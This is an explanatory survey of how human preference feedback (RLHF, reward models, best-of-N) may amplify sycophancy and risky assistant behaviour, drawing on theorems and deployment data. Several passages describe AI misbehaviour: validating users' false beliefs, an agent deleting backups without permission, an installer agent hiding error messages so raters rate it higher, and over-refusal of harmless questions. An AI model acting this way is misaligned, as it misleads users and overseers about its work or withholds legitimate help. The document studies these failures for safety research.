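# Whether human preference feedback rewards riskier behaviour in AI assistants

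## How ratings become a training signal, and what counts as risk

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude start out as language models that predict the next piece of a text. Their developers then train them further, in a phase called post-training, to answer questions and carry out tasks. In part of this phase, people judge the model's answers, and training makes the kinds of answer they liked more frequent. The best-known method for this is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) traces RLHF to revealed preference theory in economics, which holds that people's preferences can be learned from their choices.

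The answer people prefer in the moment may not be safe for them. A person may like an answer because it is right, but also because it sounds confident, agrees with them, or does what they asked when it should not have. If people reliably approve of such answers, training on approval could produce assistants that take more risks. This is plausible but not obviously true, and training on human judgments has also produced models that refuse harmless questions.

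### What the rater sees

A thumbs rating is a user's thumbs-up or thumbs-down on an assistant's answer or conversation. The user sees one answer to their own question, with no alternative to compare it with, and can choose not to rate it. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on the entire conversation around a rating, even when the user has opted out of training. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* describes a similar policy for Claude, under which Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years, separates it from the user's ID, and may train models on it.

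A pairwise preference is a rater's choice of the better of two answers to the same prompt. Paid raters make many of these choices, following the developer's written instructions. Users also make some, without instructions, when an app shows them two answers and asks which they prefer. This matters for risk because a developer can tell paid raters, but not users, to mark down dangerous answers. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes an early Anthropic interface in which raters chatted with a model and marked their preference on an eight-point scale. The developers then reduced each mark to a win or loss before training on it, so slight and strong preferences counted the same.

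Winning a comparison is also weak evidence that an answer is good. Lambert points out that the chosen answer only has to beat the alternative shown, and both may be wrong.

Whichever form the feedback takes, raters usually give it soon after reading, before anyone has acted on the advice. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) note that most preference datasets therefore capture short-term preferences, which may not match people's long-term interests. Raters may also see too little to judge accurately. Casper and colleagues describe an experiment in which people judged a simulated robot hand from flat images. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object instead of towards the object, because raters couldn't tell the difference on screen.

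A rater who also wrote the prompt is poorly placed to judge an answer that disputes an opinion they expressed there. Lambert lists as an open question whether a different person should do the judging to avoid sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgment.

### From one choice to a changed model

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey, follow a real comparison from a public dataset called PRISM. A person asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, as of its last update, and advised checking a recent source. The person preferred the second answer. (One pair proves nothing about people in general, but here a hedged answer beat a blunt one that was out of date.)

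To learn from many such choices, developers assume that every answer has a hidden score, r, and that the gap between two scores fixes how likely a rater is to choose one answer over the other. The usual formula is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a 50% probability that raters choose A. A one-point lead for A raises this to about 73%, and a two-point lead to about 88%. Conversely, if raters choose A three times out of four, A must lead by the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1 points.

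The scores come from a reward model, which developers train on human preferences. It is typically a language model with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible under the formula. In the South African example, training raises the score of the Ramaphosa answer and lowers the other, with a large adjustment if the reward model had the order wrong and a small one if it already had it right. The data record which answer the rater chose, but not why. The rater may have preferred it for the correct name, the caution or just the length, and only the pattern across thousands of other pairs can separate these reasons.

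Liu and colleagues stress that pairwise data identify only the differences between scores. If every answer's score rose by ten points, the formula would predict the same choices. The scale therefore has no natural zero and no point at which an answer becomes acceptable. When both answers in a pair are dangerous, the rater still marks one as better.

The next step is to change the assistant. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Left alone, this can push the model into odd corners where the reward model's scores are mistaken. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the base policy, meaning the model as it answers before optimisation against the reward:

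average reward − τ × KL(new policy, base policy)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average logarithm of how much likelier the new policy makes its own answers than the base policy did. An answer that has become ten times as likely incurs a penalty of about 2.3τ (the natural logarithm of 10, times τ), which its reward has to offset. A small τ therefore permits a large departure from the base policy. Choosing τ is one way to set the optimisation pressure, which is how strongly training or selection pushes a model towards high-scoring answers.

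Best-of-N applies pressure without retraining the model. The developer draws N answers from the model and keeps the one the reward model scores highest, so a larger N means more pressure. A third route, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), skips the separate reward model. It takes the ratio of an answer's probability under the assistant to its probability under the base policy, and uses τ times the logarithm of that ratio as the reward in the Bradley-Terry formula. It then trains the assistant directly on the pairs, which raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. Thumbs ratings don't come in pairs, but Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which Lambert mentions, works from single answers marked good or bad.

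According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), developers of production systems rarely go from people's choices to a trained model in a single pass. They keep updating the preference data, the reward models and the safety policies, so a bias can enter or be caught at several points.

### How much of post-training rests on human preferences

Nobody outside the companies knows the share, and the documents they publish do not give it.

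Developers now use several other training signals alongside human preferences. One is a written specification, such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude or OpenAI's Model Spec. It describes how the assistant should behave, and developers can use it to generate training examples. Another is AI feedback. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) defines its classic form as training a reward model on preferences or critiques from a model instead of human labels. For mathematics and code, developers can check answers automatically against a known solution. For open-ended tasks, *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria that a language model marks one by one and combines into a reward.

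OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually direct account of how the company combines training rewards. OpenAI first fine-tunes a model on ideal responses written by humans or existing models. It then runs reinforcement learning with rewards for correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with the Model Spec and whether users like the answer, among other things. The weights on these rewards shape the result, and OpenAI does not disclose them.

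The 2026 documents give less detail. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which European law requires, confirms that the company used synthetic data, used preference data during reinforcement learning, and may have used conversations submitted through the thumbs buttons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 adds that paid workers help improve its models through "preference selection", and describes the values in the constitution as the aim of post-training. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists users' interactions with ChatGPT and Codex, synthetic data, and material from vendors and professionals, but has no entry for preferences. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a review of 80 such summaries, found many of the same gaps.

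The best available statement of how much human feedback matters is qualitative. Sharma and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, write that post-training has moved well beyond human feedback alone but that such feedback still plays "a central role". Human ratings and choices therefore seem to be only part of what shapes a modern assistant, but AI feedback has not removed their influence. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that AI feedback may inherit the biases of the model that does the judging. If human approval shaped that model, its judgments could pass on a human bias.

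### What counts as a risky response

A risky response is an answer or action with a higher expected harm, to the user or to others, than an available alternative. Expected harm depends on both the chance and the severity of harm, judged at the time of the response, so a reckless answer that happens to turn out well is still risky. A risky response is not always a bad one, since the benefit may be worth the extra harm. Refusing a request can also be risky, for example when someone urgently needs medical information.

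Five kinds come up in the evidence:

1. Unwarranted confidence. A user asks whether two medicines are safe together, and the assistant says yes without knowing.
2. Compliance with a harmful request. A user asks for an email that will trick a colleague into giving up a password, and the assistant writes it.
3. Validation of a false belief or a bad plan. A user believes that strangers are conspiring against him, and the assistant confirms it. Sharma and colleagues found conversations of roughly this type in real use.
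4. An agent's action taken without permission. A user asks an assistant with access to her computer to free some disk space, and it deletes her backups without asking.
5. Skilled help with something dangerous. A user asks why a procedure for producing a toxin keeps failing, and the assistant finds the fault.

Skilled help differs from the other risks because the accuracy that makes it useful can also make it harmful. If two answers explain a toxin procedure and one gets the crucial step wrong, the correct answer is both more useful and more harmful. Anthropic's threshold for concern about known chemical and biological weapons also defines danger by usefulness, since a model crosses it if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make and deploy them.

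A rater can therefore favour the riskier answer here without liking risk or being careless, because that answer is more accurate, more complete and clearer. A rater who looked up the facts about the medicines would probably switch to the more careful answer, but looking up the facts about the toxin only strengthens the case for the dangerous one. Better-informed raters can't fix this unless harm also counts, either because the instructions ask raters to weigh it or because a separate reward model scores it.

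Weighing harm can also lead an assistant to refuse legitimate requests, since most people who ask about laboratory work or computer security have ordinary reasons. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 refuses malicious cyber requests in its coding tool much more reliably than its predecessor, but also refuses more requests it should have accepted.

### Four claims that need separate evidence

The statement that human feedback makes assistants riskier combines four claims: raters prefer the risky response, the reward model learns this preference, training amplifies it, and the deployed assistant behaves accordingly. Any of the first three can be true while the next is false.

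Evidence about raters has to come from people's judgments, and the clearest evidence is a choice between a risky and a safer answer to the same prompt. Thumbs ratings are harder to interpret because the user never saw the safer answer. If risky conversations get more thumbs-ups, this may be because of the risk, the topic, or the kind of people who talk about it.

Researchers can test a reward model by having it score matched answers and seeing which it ranks higher. Its rankings may differ from those of the raters or of another reward model. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) reports an example from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. The harmlessness reward model used in training gave high scores to refusals of harmless questions, including one about the health benefits of yogurt. A second harmlessness model, not used in training, penalised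 the same refusals. The first model's error was towards too much caution, and asking raters for their views would not have revealed it.

Showing that training amplifies risky behaviour requires an experiment that compares the base policy with the optimised one, ideally at several levels of optimisation pressure. Finding a biased reward model isn't enough, because amplification also depends on other conditions, such as which answers the base policy produces. Other rewards may also counteract the bias.

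Studying behaviour after release requires testing the finished assistant or sampling real conversations. These methods show what the assistant does but rarely why. Casper and colleagues noted in 2023 that sycophancy also occurs in models before any training on human feedback, and that it was unclear how much of it RLHF causes. Developers can sometimes say more about causes because they know what they changed. OpenAI, for example, linked the sycophancy of its April 2025 GPT-4o update partly to a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Later training can also reverse a tendency. Although Anthropic still pays people to choose between answers, it reports markedly less sycophancy in Sonnet 5 than in Sonnet 4.6, along with slightly more answers that are too discouraging or moralising.

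## Theory: when a bias in ratings becomes a bias in behaviour

Whether training amplifies a bias in ratings is partly a mathematical question. Given the base policy and the reward for each answer, one can calculate which behaviours become more common and by how much. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) does this for a narrow form of sycophancy, endorsing a false belief that the user has stated or implied. The paper does not study risk in general, but its main theorem holds for any behaviour, including risky responses.

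### Optimisation as reweighting

Shapira and colleagues measure optimisation pressure by β, which is 1/τ, so a weaker penalty for moving away from the base policy means a higher β. If training finds the exact optimum, each answer gets a new probability:

new probability = base probability × e^(β × reward) / Z

Z is the average of e^(β × reward) over the base policy's answers, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. In this idealised picture, training only makes existing answers more or less common, by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward.

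Suppose a base policy gives a risky response 10% of the time, and in every mixed pair (one risky response, one safe one) the risky response has a 60% chance of being the one raters choose. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, each risky response then scores 0.405 points (the natural logarithm of 60/40) higher than each safe one.

At a pressure of 1, a risky response becomes 1.5 times as likely relative to a safe one. If there were 10 risky responses for every 90 safe ones, there are now 15, so the risky share rises from 10% to 14%. At a pressure of 5, the factor is 1.5 to the fifth power, or about 7.6, and the share reaches 46%. At a pressure of 10, the share is 86.5%. Raters who lean only slightly towards risk could therefore produce an assistant that is risky most of the time, if nothing else in training pushed the other way.

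Theorem 1 of the paper generalises this calculation. Let g be any number that describes an answer, such as 1 for a risky response and 0 for a safe one. Then:

change in the average of g = Cov(g, e^(β × reward)) / Z

The covariance, taken over the base policy's answers, is the average of g × e^(β × reward) minus the product of the averages of g and e^(β × reward). It is positive when answers with a high g also tend to have a high e^(β × reward). The proof starts from the new policy's average of g, which equals the base policy's average of g × e^(β × reward), divided by Z. Subtracting the base policy's average of g leaves the covariance divided by Z.

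The function g only has to be bounded and measurable, which any practical measure of harm would be. Setting g to the amount of harm an answer would do gives the change in expected harm directly. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) uses similar reasoning for a bias that depends on the rater's state rather than on whether the answer agrees with the prompt. Neither work shows that raters favour risk.

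For a behaviour that is either present or absent, the formula becomes:

change in share = p × (1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here p is the behaviour's share under the base policy, m₁ is the average of e^(β × reward) among answers that show the behaviour, and m₀ is the same average among the other answers. The behaviour becomes more common exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. The factor p × (1 − p) approaches zero when the base policy almost always or almost never shows the behaviour. Shapira and colleagues infer that if a base policy sticks to the facts whatever the user believes, training has almost nothing to amplify.

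This is only partly reassuring about risk. At a pressure of 5, a response that appears once in 10,000 answers but scores 2 points above the rest would make up 69% of the output. But real algorithms learn from answers they have sampled, and they might never sample this one.

When pressure is weak, the formula simplifies further because e^(β × reward) is close to 1 + β × reward. The change in share is roughly β × p × (1 − p) times the mean gap, which is the average reward of the risky responses minus that of the safe ones. Theorem 2 extends this to many prompts. If the covariance between behaviour and reward is positive on average, the behaviour increases at every pressure up to some limit. The theorem does not give the limit, which may be low.

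Best-of-N works in a similar way, except that only the ranking of answers matters. Let U be the fraction of the base policy's answers that score no higher than a given answer. By Theorem 3:

change in the average of g = N × Cov(g, U^(N−1))

In the example above, every risky response outscores every safe one, so best-of-N returns a risky response whenever at least one of the N draws is risky. That happens 34% of the time with four draws and 81% with sixteen. These figures would be the same if raters chose the risky response 51% of the time instead of 60%, because the size of the lead doesn't matter. The effect is weaker with real scores, which overlap. Best-of-N also can't return an answer the model didn't draw, so the one-in-10,000 response would come up at most 0.16% of the time with sixteen draws.

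### From raters' choices to rewards

The analysis so far takes the rewards as given. To trace them back to the raters, Shapira and colleagues define a quantity that amounts to the mixed-pair tilt. It is the log-odds that raters choose the risky response in a mixed pair, averaged over mixed pairs drawn from the base policy. In their case, the risky response is the one that agrees with the user's false belief. The tilt is zero if raters favour neither response on average, and 0.405 if they choose the risky response 60% of the time in every pair.

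Theorem 4 covers the ideal case, in which the reward model has unlimited data and can give any answer any score, and raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly. The mean gap is then positive if and only if the tilt is positive. The proof shows that the two are equal. The difference between two answers' scores must match the log-odds of the choice between them, so the average difference (the mean gap) must equal the average log-odds (the tilt).

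Real choices may not fit any set of scores. The paper gives an example with four answers, where A and B agree with the user and C and D correct them. Raters prefer D to C 94% of the time and C to B 64% of the time, yet they prefer B to D 98% of the time. Because these preferences run in a circle, no scores can reproduce them. The tilt is 0.32 in favour of agreement, but the best-fitting scores favour correction by 0.07. Theorem 5 limits how far the two can diverge:

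mean gap ≥ tilt − ε / (δ × (1 − δ))

ε is the reward model's average error in predicting the choice probabilities on mixed pairs, and all those probabilities must lie between δ and 1 − δ. With a tilt of 0.405 and probabilities between 10% and 90%, the theorem guarantees a positive gap as long as the average error is below 3.6 percentage points. If some probabilities are as extreme as 2%, the error has to be below 0.8 points. The guarantee is thus weakest when raters almost unanimously reject some of the risky responses, which is what one would hope for with the most dangerous ones.

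There is some evidence of a bias towards agreement. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2024) analysed existing preference data and found that raters were more likely to prefer a response when it matched the user's views. A bias towards risk has to be measured separately, over many choices, because a probability can't be estimated from a single choice.

### When the average misleads

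Risky responses differ in severity, and raters may like some and strongly dislike others. Suppose again that risky responses make up 10% of the base policy's output. Nine in ten are mild and win 55% of their mixed pairs (log-odds of 0.20), while the rest are severe and win only 2% (log-odds of −3.89). The average tilt is −0.21, so on balance raters oppose risk.

Weak pressure lowers the total, as the theory predicts, but only from 10% to 9.84%, at a pressure of about 0.19. The total is back at 10% by a pressure of 0.43 and keeps rising after that.

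| Pressure | Mild | Severe | All risky responses | Harm per 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0% | 1.0% | 10.0% | 29 |
| 1 | 10.9% | 0.02% | 10.9% | 11 |
| 5 | 21.4% | almost 0 | 21.4% | 21 |
| 10 | 42.7% | almost 0 | 42.7% | 43 |

The severe responses make the average tilt negative, but training nearly eliminates them early on. Raters slightly prefer the mild responses that remain, so further training makes those more common.

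Whether this counts as an improvement depends on how much worse the severe responses are. The last column gives the harm if a mild response does one unit and a severe one does twenty. At a pressure of 1, the assistant gives risky responses slightly more often but does much less harm. At 10, it does more harm than the base policy, although a developer who checked only for severe failures would see nothing wrong.

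These numbers are invented, but Shapira and colleagues prove that the problem is general. Raters can choose agreement in nearly all mixed pairs while the average reward still favours correction, if they reject a few agreeing answers strongly enough.

Strong pressure can also reverse a bias towards bad behaviour. In another of the paper's constructions, every agreeing answer gets the same score, while corrections mostly score lower but occasionally much higher. For example, agreement might score 1, while 99% of corrections score 0 and 1% score 5. Agreement has the higher average, so weak pressure makes it more common. Just above a pressure of 1, the rare high-scoring corrections become common enough to push agreement below its original share. The sign of the tilt therefore reliably predicts the direction of change only early in training.

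### Tests with public reward models

To see how often a reward gap occurs in practice, Shapira and colleagues used factual questions that included the user's opinion. In one example, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat if you don't exercise, and says they think it can but aren't sure. In another set of prompts, the user challenges the model's first answer and asks whether it is sure.

For each prompt, a model wrote 64 agreeing answers when told to support the user's view and 64 correcting answers when told to put accuracy first. Three public reward models, all trained on human comparisons, then scored the answers. The agreeing answers got the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. This rate was similar across the three models, even though the largest was more than ten times the size of the smallest.

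The reward models favoured correction on most prompts and may have favoured accuracy on average. But the theory applies to each prompt separately, and on a large minority of prompts the models still gave higher scores to responses that did not correct the error.

The instructions could account for part of that gap. An answer written to support the user may also be warmer or more assertive, and reward models may score those qualities highly whether or not the answer agrees with the user. The experimenters acknowledge this, and they did not control for length or sentiment. Some prompts are also poor examples of a false belief. One asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue, so there is no error to correct.

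A second experiment tested whether the gap predicts behaviour. Shapira and colleagues sorted the prompts by the sign of the gap and applied best-of-N to answers from a separate model that was not instructed to agree or correct. As N increased, sycophancy rose on prompts where the gap favoured agreement and fell on prompts where it favoured correction. This is good evidence that a gap measured on artificial answers carries over to ordinary ones. It is weaker evidence about raters, because the experiment used the same kind of reward score to sort the prompts and select the answers, and included no new human choices. The model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it, though this comparison covered only one pair of models.

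Training in practice departs from the theory in several ways. Reward models learn from limited data and can't represent every pattern of preference, and training stops short of the exact optimum. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that these approximations could alter the predicted effects. Developers also combine several rewards, and "reward" in the formulas means the total. Under weak pressure, the total gap is the weighted sum of the gaps from each reward. For example, an equally weighted safety reward with a gap of 0.4 against risk would cancel a gap of 0.4 in favour of risk from user ratings.

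### A penalty that blocks amplification

If developers can't remove the bias from the ratings, they can subtract a penalty from the reward. Shapira and colleagues look for the policy that stays as close as possible to the ordinary optimised one without being more sycophantic than the base policy. Theorem 6 shows that exactly one such policy exists. Training produces it if the developer subtracts λ from the reward of every answer that agrees with a false belief, where:

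λ = max(0, (1/β) × ln(m₁ / m₀))

Applied to risk, the formula gives a penalty of 0.405 in the first example at every pressure. This cancels the raters' preference, so the share of risky responses stays at 10%. In the example with severe cases, the penalty is zero at a pressure of 0.19, where risk falls without one, and about 0.10 at a pressure of 1. The penalty only prevents an increase in risk, so a base policy that is already too risky stays too risky.

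A separate penalty for each prompt would be impractical, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty for all prompts with false beliefs. This penalty keeps the average steady but allows increases on individual prompts. They didn't test either version, but they cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement score reduced sycophancy under best-of-N.

The harder requirement is a reliable detector. Users often imply a belief without stating it, and an answer can endorse that belief mildly or by omission. Any detector will make mistakes, and training against it favours answers that exploit them. A detector for risk would also have to estimate harm, and it couldn't rely on factual errors as a warning sign when an answer gives skilled help with something dangerous.

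Shapira and colleagues also suggest that using independent raters could reduce the bias at its source. Raters may favour agreement because it feels supportive, or because they share the user's mistaken belief. If shared beliefs matter a lot, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. The researchers conjecture, but did not test, that training on such ratings produces more sycophantic reward models and assistants than training on independent raters' choices. The conjecture matters for thumbs ratings, where the rater is nearly always the person who asked.

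### Harm that raters cannot see

Ratings can tilt towards risk even when raters don't like risk, because they may not see it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses raters who observe only part of what an AI system did. Such partial views are increasingly common, because assistants now browse, run code and edit files in the background, while the user may see only a summary.

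In this model, the rater forms a belief about what happened from what is visible, then prefers the case with the higher expected value under that belief. The developer trains the policy as if the rater had seen everything. Training therefore produces the policy that looks best to the rater, which may not be the best policy.

The paper's main example is an agent that installs software while the rater reads a log. The agent can redirect error messages so that they never reach the log. If the log has no entry for a package, the rater can't tell whether the agent skipped the installation or hid a failure. Suppose a visible failure is worth −5 to the user, a hidden failure −6 and a skipped installation 0. A rater who thinks there is a 20% chance that a missing entry means a hidden failure will value the missing entry at −1.2. That is 3.8 points higher than −5, so the rater prefers the hidden failure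 to the visible one about 98% of the time, even though the hidden failure is worse for the user.

Hiding errors also gives the agent an incentive to take risks. A successful attempt appears in the log and earns approval, while a failed one leaves the log looking as though the agent did nothing.

Lang and colleagues name two faults that can result. In deceptive inflation, a policy looks better than the truly best policy, and the rater overestimates it by more. In overjustification, the rater underestimates the policy by less than the truly best one, but its true value is lower because the agent gives up too much to make a good impression. For example, an agent might print long logs that the user doesn't want, because the rater distrusts silence. They prove in Theorem 4.5 that a policy that is best by appearances but not in reality must show at least one of these faults relative to a policy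 that is best in reality but not by appearances.

This result is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Overjustification is wasteful but may not be dangerous, and the theorem does not show how large either fault will be. The theorem also assumes that a given state of the world always looks the same to the rater. The examples use small artificial environments and simulated raters, who calculate expected values and choose using a formula like the Bradley-Terry model's. The researchers regard this picture of raters as optimistic, since real people reason less carefully.

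Developers can also give raters more to look at, or check the outcome automatically, for instance by testing whether the software runs. Or they can model what the rater believed. In three of four simulated cases, this led to the best policy where ordinary training had failed. But it requires knowing the rater's beliefs, and sometimes even that is not enough. For example, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so developers cannot learn from any number of choices how much the user minds the suppression.

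### Raters who want different things

Pooling many people's choices can bias the reward even when each person sees everything and judges well. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study "hidden context", which is anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't given to the reward model as input, such as the rater's income, expertise or reading of the instructions.

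They prove that a reward model trained on pooled choices ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others. Each choice counts once, however much is at stake for the person making it. In their example, a company trains a college admissions assistant on feedback from mostly wealthy students, who would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. The assistant learns to mention the grant less. If the information is worth 10 points to the 20% of students who need it and −1 point to the rest, its average value is 1.2 points, but it loses 80% of its comparisons.

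A safety warning that bores most users but protects a few could disappear for the same reason. Pooling also changes the earlier example, in which raters rejected severe responses 98% of the time and training nearly eliminated them. Suppose that only a tenth of raters recognise the danger and always reject these responses, while the others choose them 55% of the time, as they do the mild ones. The severe responses then win 49.5% of their pairs. Their log-odds rise from −3.89 to −0.02, and the overall tilt changes from −0.21 to +0.18. At a pressure of 1, severe responses would still make up 0.96% of the output, almost as much as before training. A few experts in a large pool therefore offer little protection if the developer gives their choices the same weight as everyone else's.

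Siththaranjan and colleagues tested a related case with HH-RLHF, a dataset in which some raters judged helpfulness and others judged harmlessness. They gave reward models pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick an assistant into a harmful answer. A reward model trained only on the helpfulness choices scored the harmful response higher in 52.4% of pairs. One trained only on the harmlessness choices did so in 3.7%, but it was no better than chance at recognising helpful answers to ordinary prompts. A model trained on both sets still scored the harmful response higher in 25.1% of pairs, even though half its data came from raters judging harmlessness.

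The proposed remedy is a reward model that estimates a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. The range should be wide where raters disagree, and the developer can rank answers by the low end of the range. In one version, this cut the rate at which the reward model preferred harmful responses from 32.1% to 13.4%, with no loss of accuracy on helpfulness. The test covered only the scoring of fixed responses, not the training of an assistant.

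The Borda result assumes unlimited data, a reward model that can give any answer any score, and comparisons between answers picked uniformly at random. In practice, the answers come from particular models and cover some kinds of response much more than others. Pooling ratings is harmless when the hidden differences between raters act like random noise that is independent and equally spread for every answer, because the ranking then matches the one by average value. This condition is unlikely to hold for risk when a few people bear most of the harm. Developers who record which instructions each rater followed can train separate reward models for helpfulness and harm and choose the weights themselves. This doesn't help when raters interpret the same instructions differently.

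## Evidence from deployed assistants

People who use an assistant for their own purposes ask real questions and face the consequences of the answers. But records of this use are harder to interpret than an experiment, because users are not randomly assigned risky or safe answers.

### What Claude users approve of

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma and colleagues examined conversations with Claude for disempowerment potential, which is the potential of a conversation to distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. They measured each type separately:

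- Reality distortion potential arises when the assistant may leave the user with false beliefs. For example, a user hears clicking sounds and suspects that a neighbour is spying through the television, and the assistant confirms it.
- Value judgment distortion potential arises when the user hands moral judgments over to the assistant, such as whether a partner is a bad person.
- Action distortion potential arises when the user hands over decisions that depend on personal values. Some users asked for the exact wording of every message to someone they were dating, and apparently sent the messages unchanged.

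The researchers used the word "potential" because a transcript rarely shows what the user values or what they did afterwards. A conversation can therefore count even if the advice was good.

The estimate of how common these conversations are comes from a sample of about 1.5 million from a single week in December 2025. One language model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical work, and a stronger one rated the remaining 110,000 as none, mild, moderate or severe on each type. Reality distortion potential was the type most often rated severe, at 0.076% of all conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any type appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle but in fewer than 1% of those on software development.

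Where reality distortion potential was moderate or severe, the assistant most often agreed with what the user already believed or gave precise answers to questions nobody could answer, such as what another person secretly felt. It seldom invented facts. Users usually asked for such confirmation and then built on it, so they may well have approved of it too.

The researchers analysed a separate set of 563,612 interactions that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Overall, 79.8% of the thumbs ratings were thumbs-up. The share was higher in conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential, for all three types. The paper shows the size of each difference only in a chart, but states that the pattern was consistent across topics.

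The ratings also differed according to what the user had apparently done. The positivity rate was higher than the baseline in conversations where users showed signs of having adopted a false belief. It was much lower where users seemed to have taken on moral judgments that weren't their own, and where they had acted on the assistant's advice in a way that seemed to conflict with their values, for instance by sending a message it had drafted and then writing that they regretted it.

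One explanation is that people can disapprove of a harm only once they notice it. Someone whose message ended a friendship knows that something went wrong, but someone who has come to believe in a nonexistent conspiracy thinks the assistant helped them see the truth. This is the problem of hidden harm from the previous section, but here the hidden harm is an error in the rater's own beliefs.

But the way the researchers identified these conversations explains part of the difference. The signs of a harmful action often included expressions of regret, which almost guaranteed a low positivity rate. For false beliefs, the signs included remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", which a dissatisfied user is unlikely to make. The result for value judgments is weaker still, because the researchers found no confirmed example to check that classifier against and detected no such case in the 1.5 million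 December conversations.

Ratings also reflect a user's regret only if the user returns to rate the conversation after seeing the consequences. If someone gives a drafted message a thumbs-up, then sends it and loses a friend over it, the rating is still positive.

### Other explanations for the higher ratings

Users did not give lower ratings to conversations containing answers that distort their beliefs and choices, but this does not show that they prefer such answers.

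The biggest gap in the evidence is that users rate only the answer they received. Suppose a user spends an hour describing a conflict with her sister, the assistant takes her side, and she gives it a thumbs-up. She might have given the same rating to an assistant that listened just as patiently and then asked how her sister saw things. Nobody knows, because she never saw that answer. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

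It is also unclear whether users were rating a single response or the whole conversation. The thumbs buttons sit under individual responses, but the researchers treated the rating as a judgment on the conversation and analysed all the turns leading up to the rated message. Many of the conversations they describe ran to dozens or hundreds of exchanges, so the passage that raised concern could be far from the response that got the thumbs-up. Long conversations may also have higher ratings because people who dislike an assistant tend to leave early.

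Only some users leave ratings, so two kinds of conversation can have different positivity rates even when users are equally satisfied with both. For example, say each kind satisfies 70% of users. If 4% of satisfied users and 2% of dissatisfied users rate the first kind, 82% of its ratings are positive. If 4% of satisfied users but only 1% of dissatisfied users rate the second kind, its positivity rate is 90%. A programmer whose code doesn't run may be more likely to click thumbs-down than someone disappointed by a conversation about their marriage. A later section explains how to correct for this.

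Timing may also contribute. The overall positivity rate rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% a year later. Disempowerment potential also became more common over this period, particularly after May 2025, so conversations with it came disproportionately from months when ratings were more positive overall. If these conversations were three times as common from June 2025 onwards as before, timing alone would bring their expected positivity rate to 81.2%, 1.4 points above the baseline. The published comparison doesn't adjust for the month, but timing could account for only a small difference.

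The model's classifications were imperfect. On 50 conversations that a person also rated, the two ratings matched exactly 74% of the time and were within one level of each other 96% of the time. A one-level error can matter because the analysis separates moderate from mild. Random errors of this kind would usually make a real difference in positivity look smaller rather than create a false one.

A supplementary analysis correlated each topic's monthly popularity with the disempowerment potential of conversations about it. The correlation was 0.92 for mental health and −0.92 for software development. Each is based on only about 14 monthly figures, and any two quantities that both rise over a year will be strongly correlated. The researchers point out that the positive correlations could arise even if users disliked disempowerment in every topic, as long as they disliked it less in some than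 in others.

Evidence about how users react to safer responses is limited. In one group of conversations, people in acute crisis refused to contact emergency services or anyone they knew, and often became angry when Claude suggested it. A thumbs-down on such a suggestion would have penalised Claude for doing the right thing. However, these cases are extreme, and the paper does not report how users rated those messages.

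### Does a reward model learn the same preference?

Even if users approve of these conversations, their approval affects training only if a reward model learns from it. The same paper tests this on a reward model about the size of Claude Sonnet 4.5, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers.

The researchers needed prompts that encourage an assistant to take over, so they had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 conversations, each ending with a user message such as a request to confirm a suspicion or make a decision. A smaller model, instructed to validate the user and give firm orders, answered each one ten times. The researchers kept the 360 prompts most likely to produce disempowering responses. They then dropped the instruction and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 responses to each prompt. Opus 4.5 judged whether each response supported the distortion.

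The researchers then applied best-of-N selection to these responses using the reward model. For comparison, they also used two artificial selectors, one that always picked a disempowering response whenever one was available and one that always avoided them. These two selectors show the most that selection could raise or lower the rate of disempowering responses.

Stronger selection with the real reward model raised the answers' reward scores but barely changed the rate of disempowering responses. In the best-of-N formula from the previous section, this means the covariance between disempowerment and an answer's rank was close to zero on average.

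This is evidence against the claim that human feedback always produces a reward model that gives higher scores to such answers. It still isn't very reassuring, since a developer might hope that a reward model trained for honesty and harmlessness would lower the rate.

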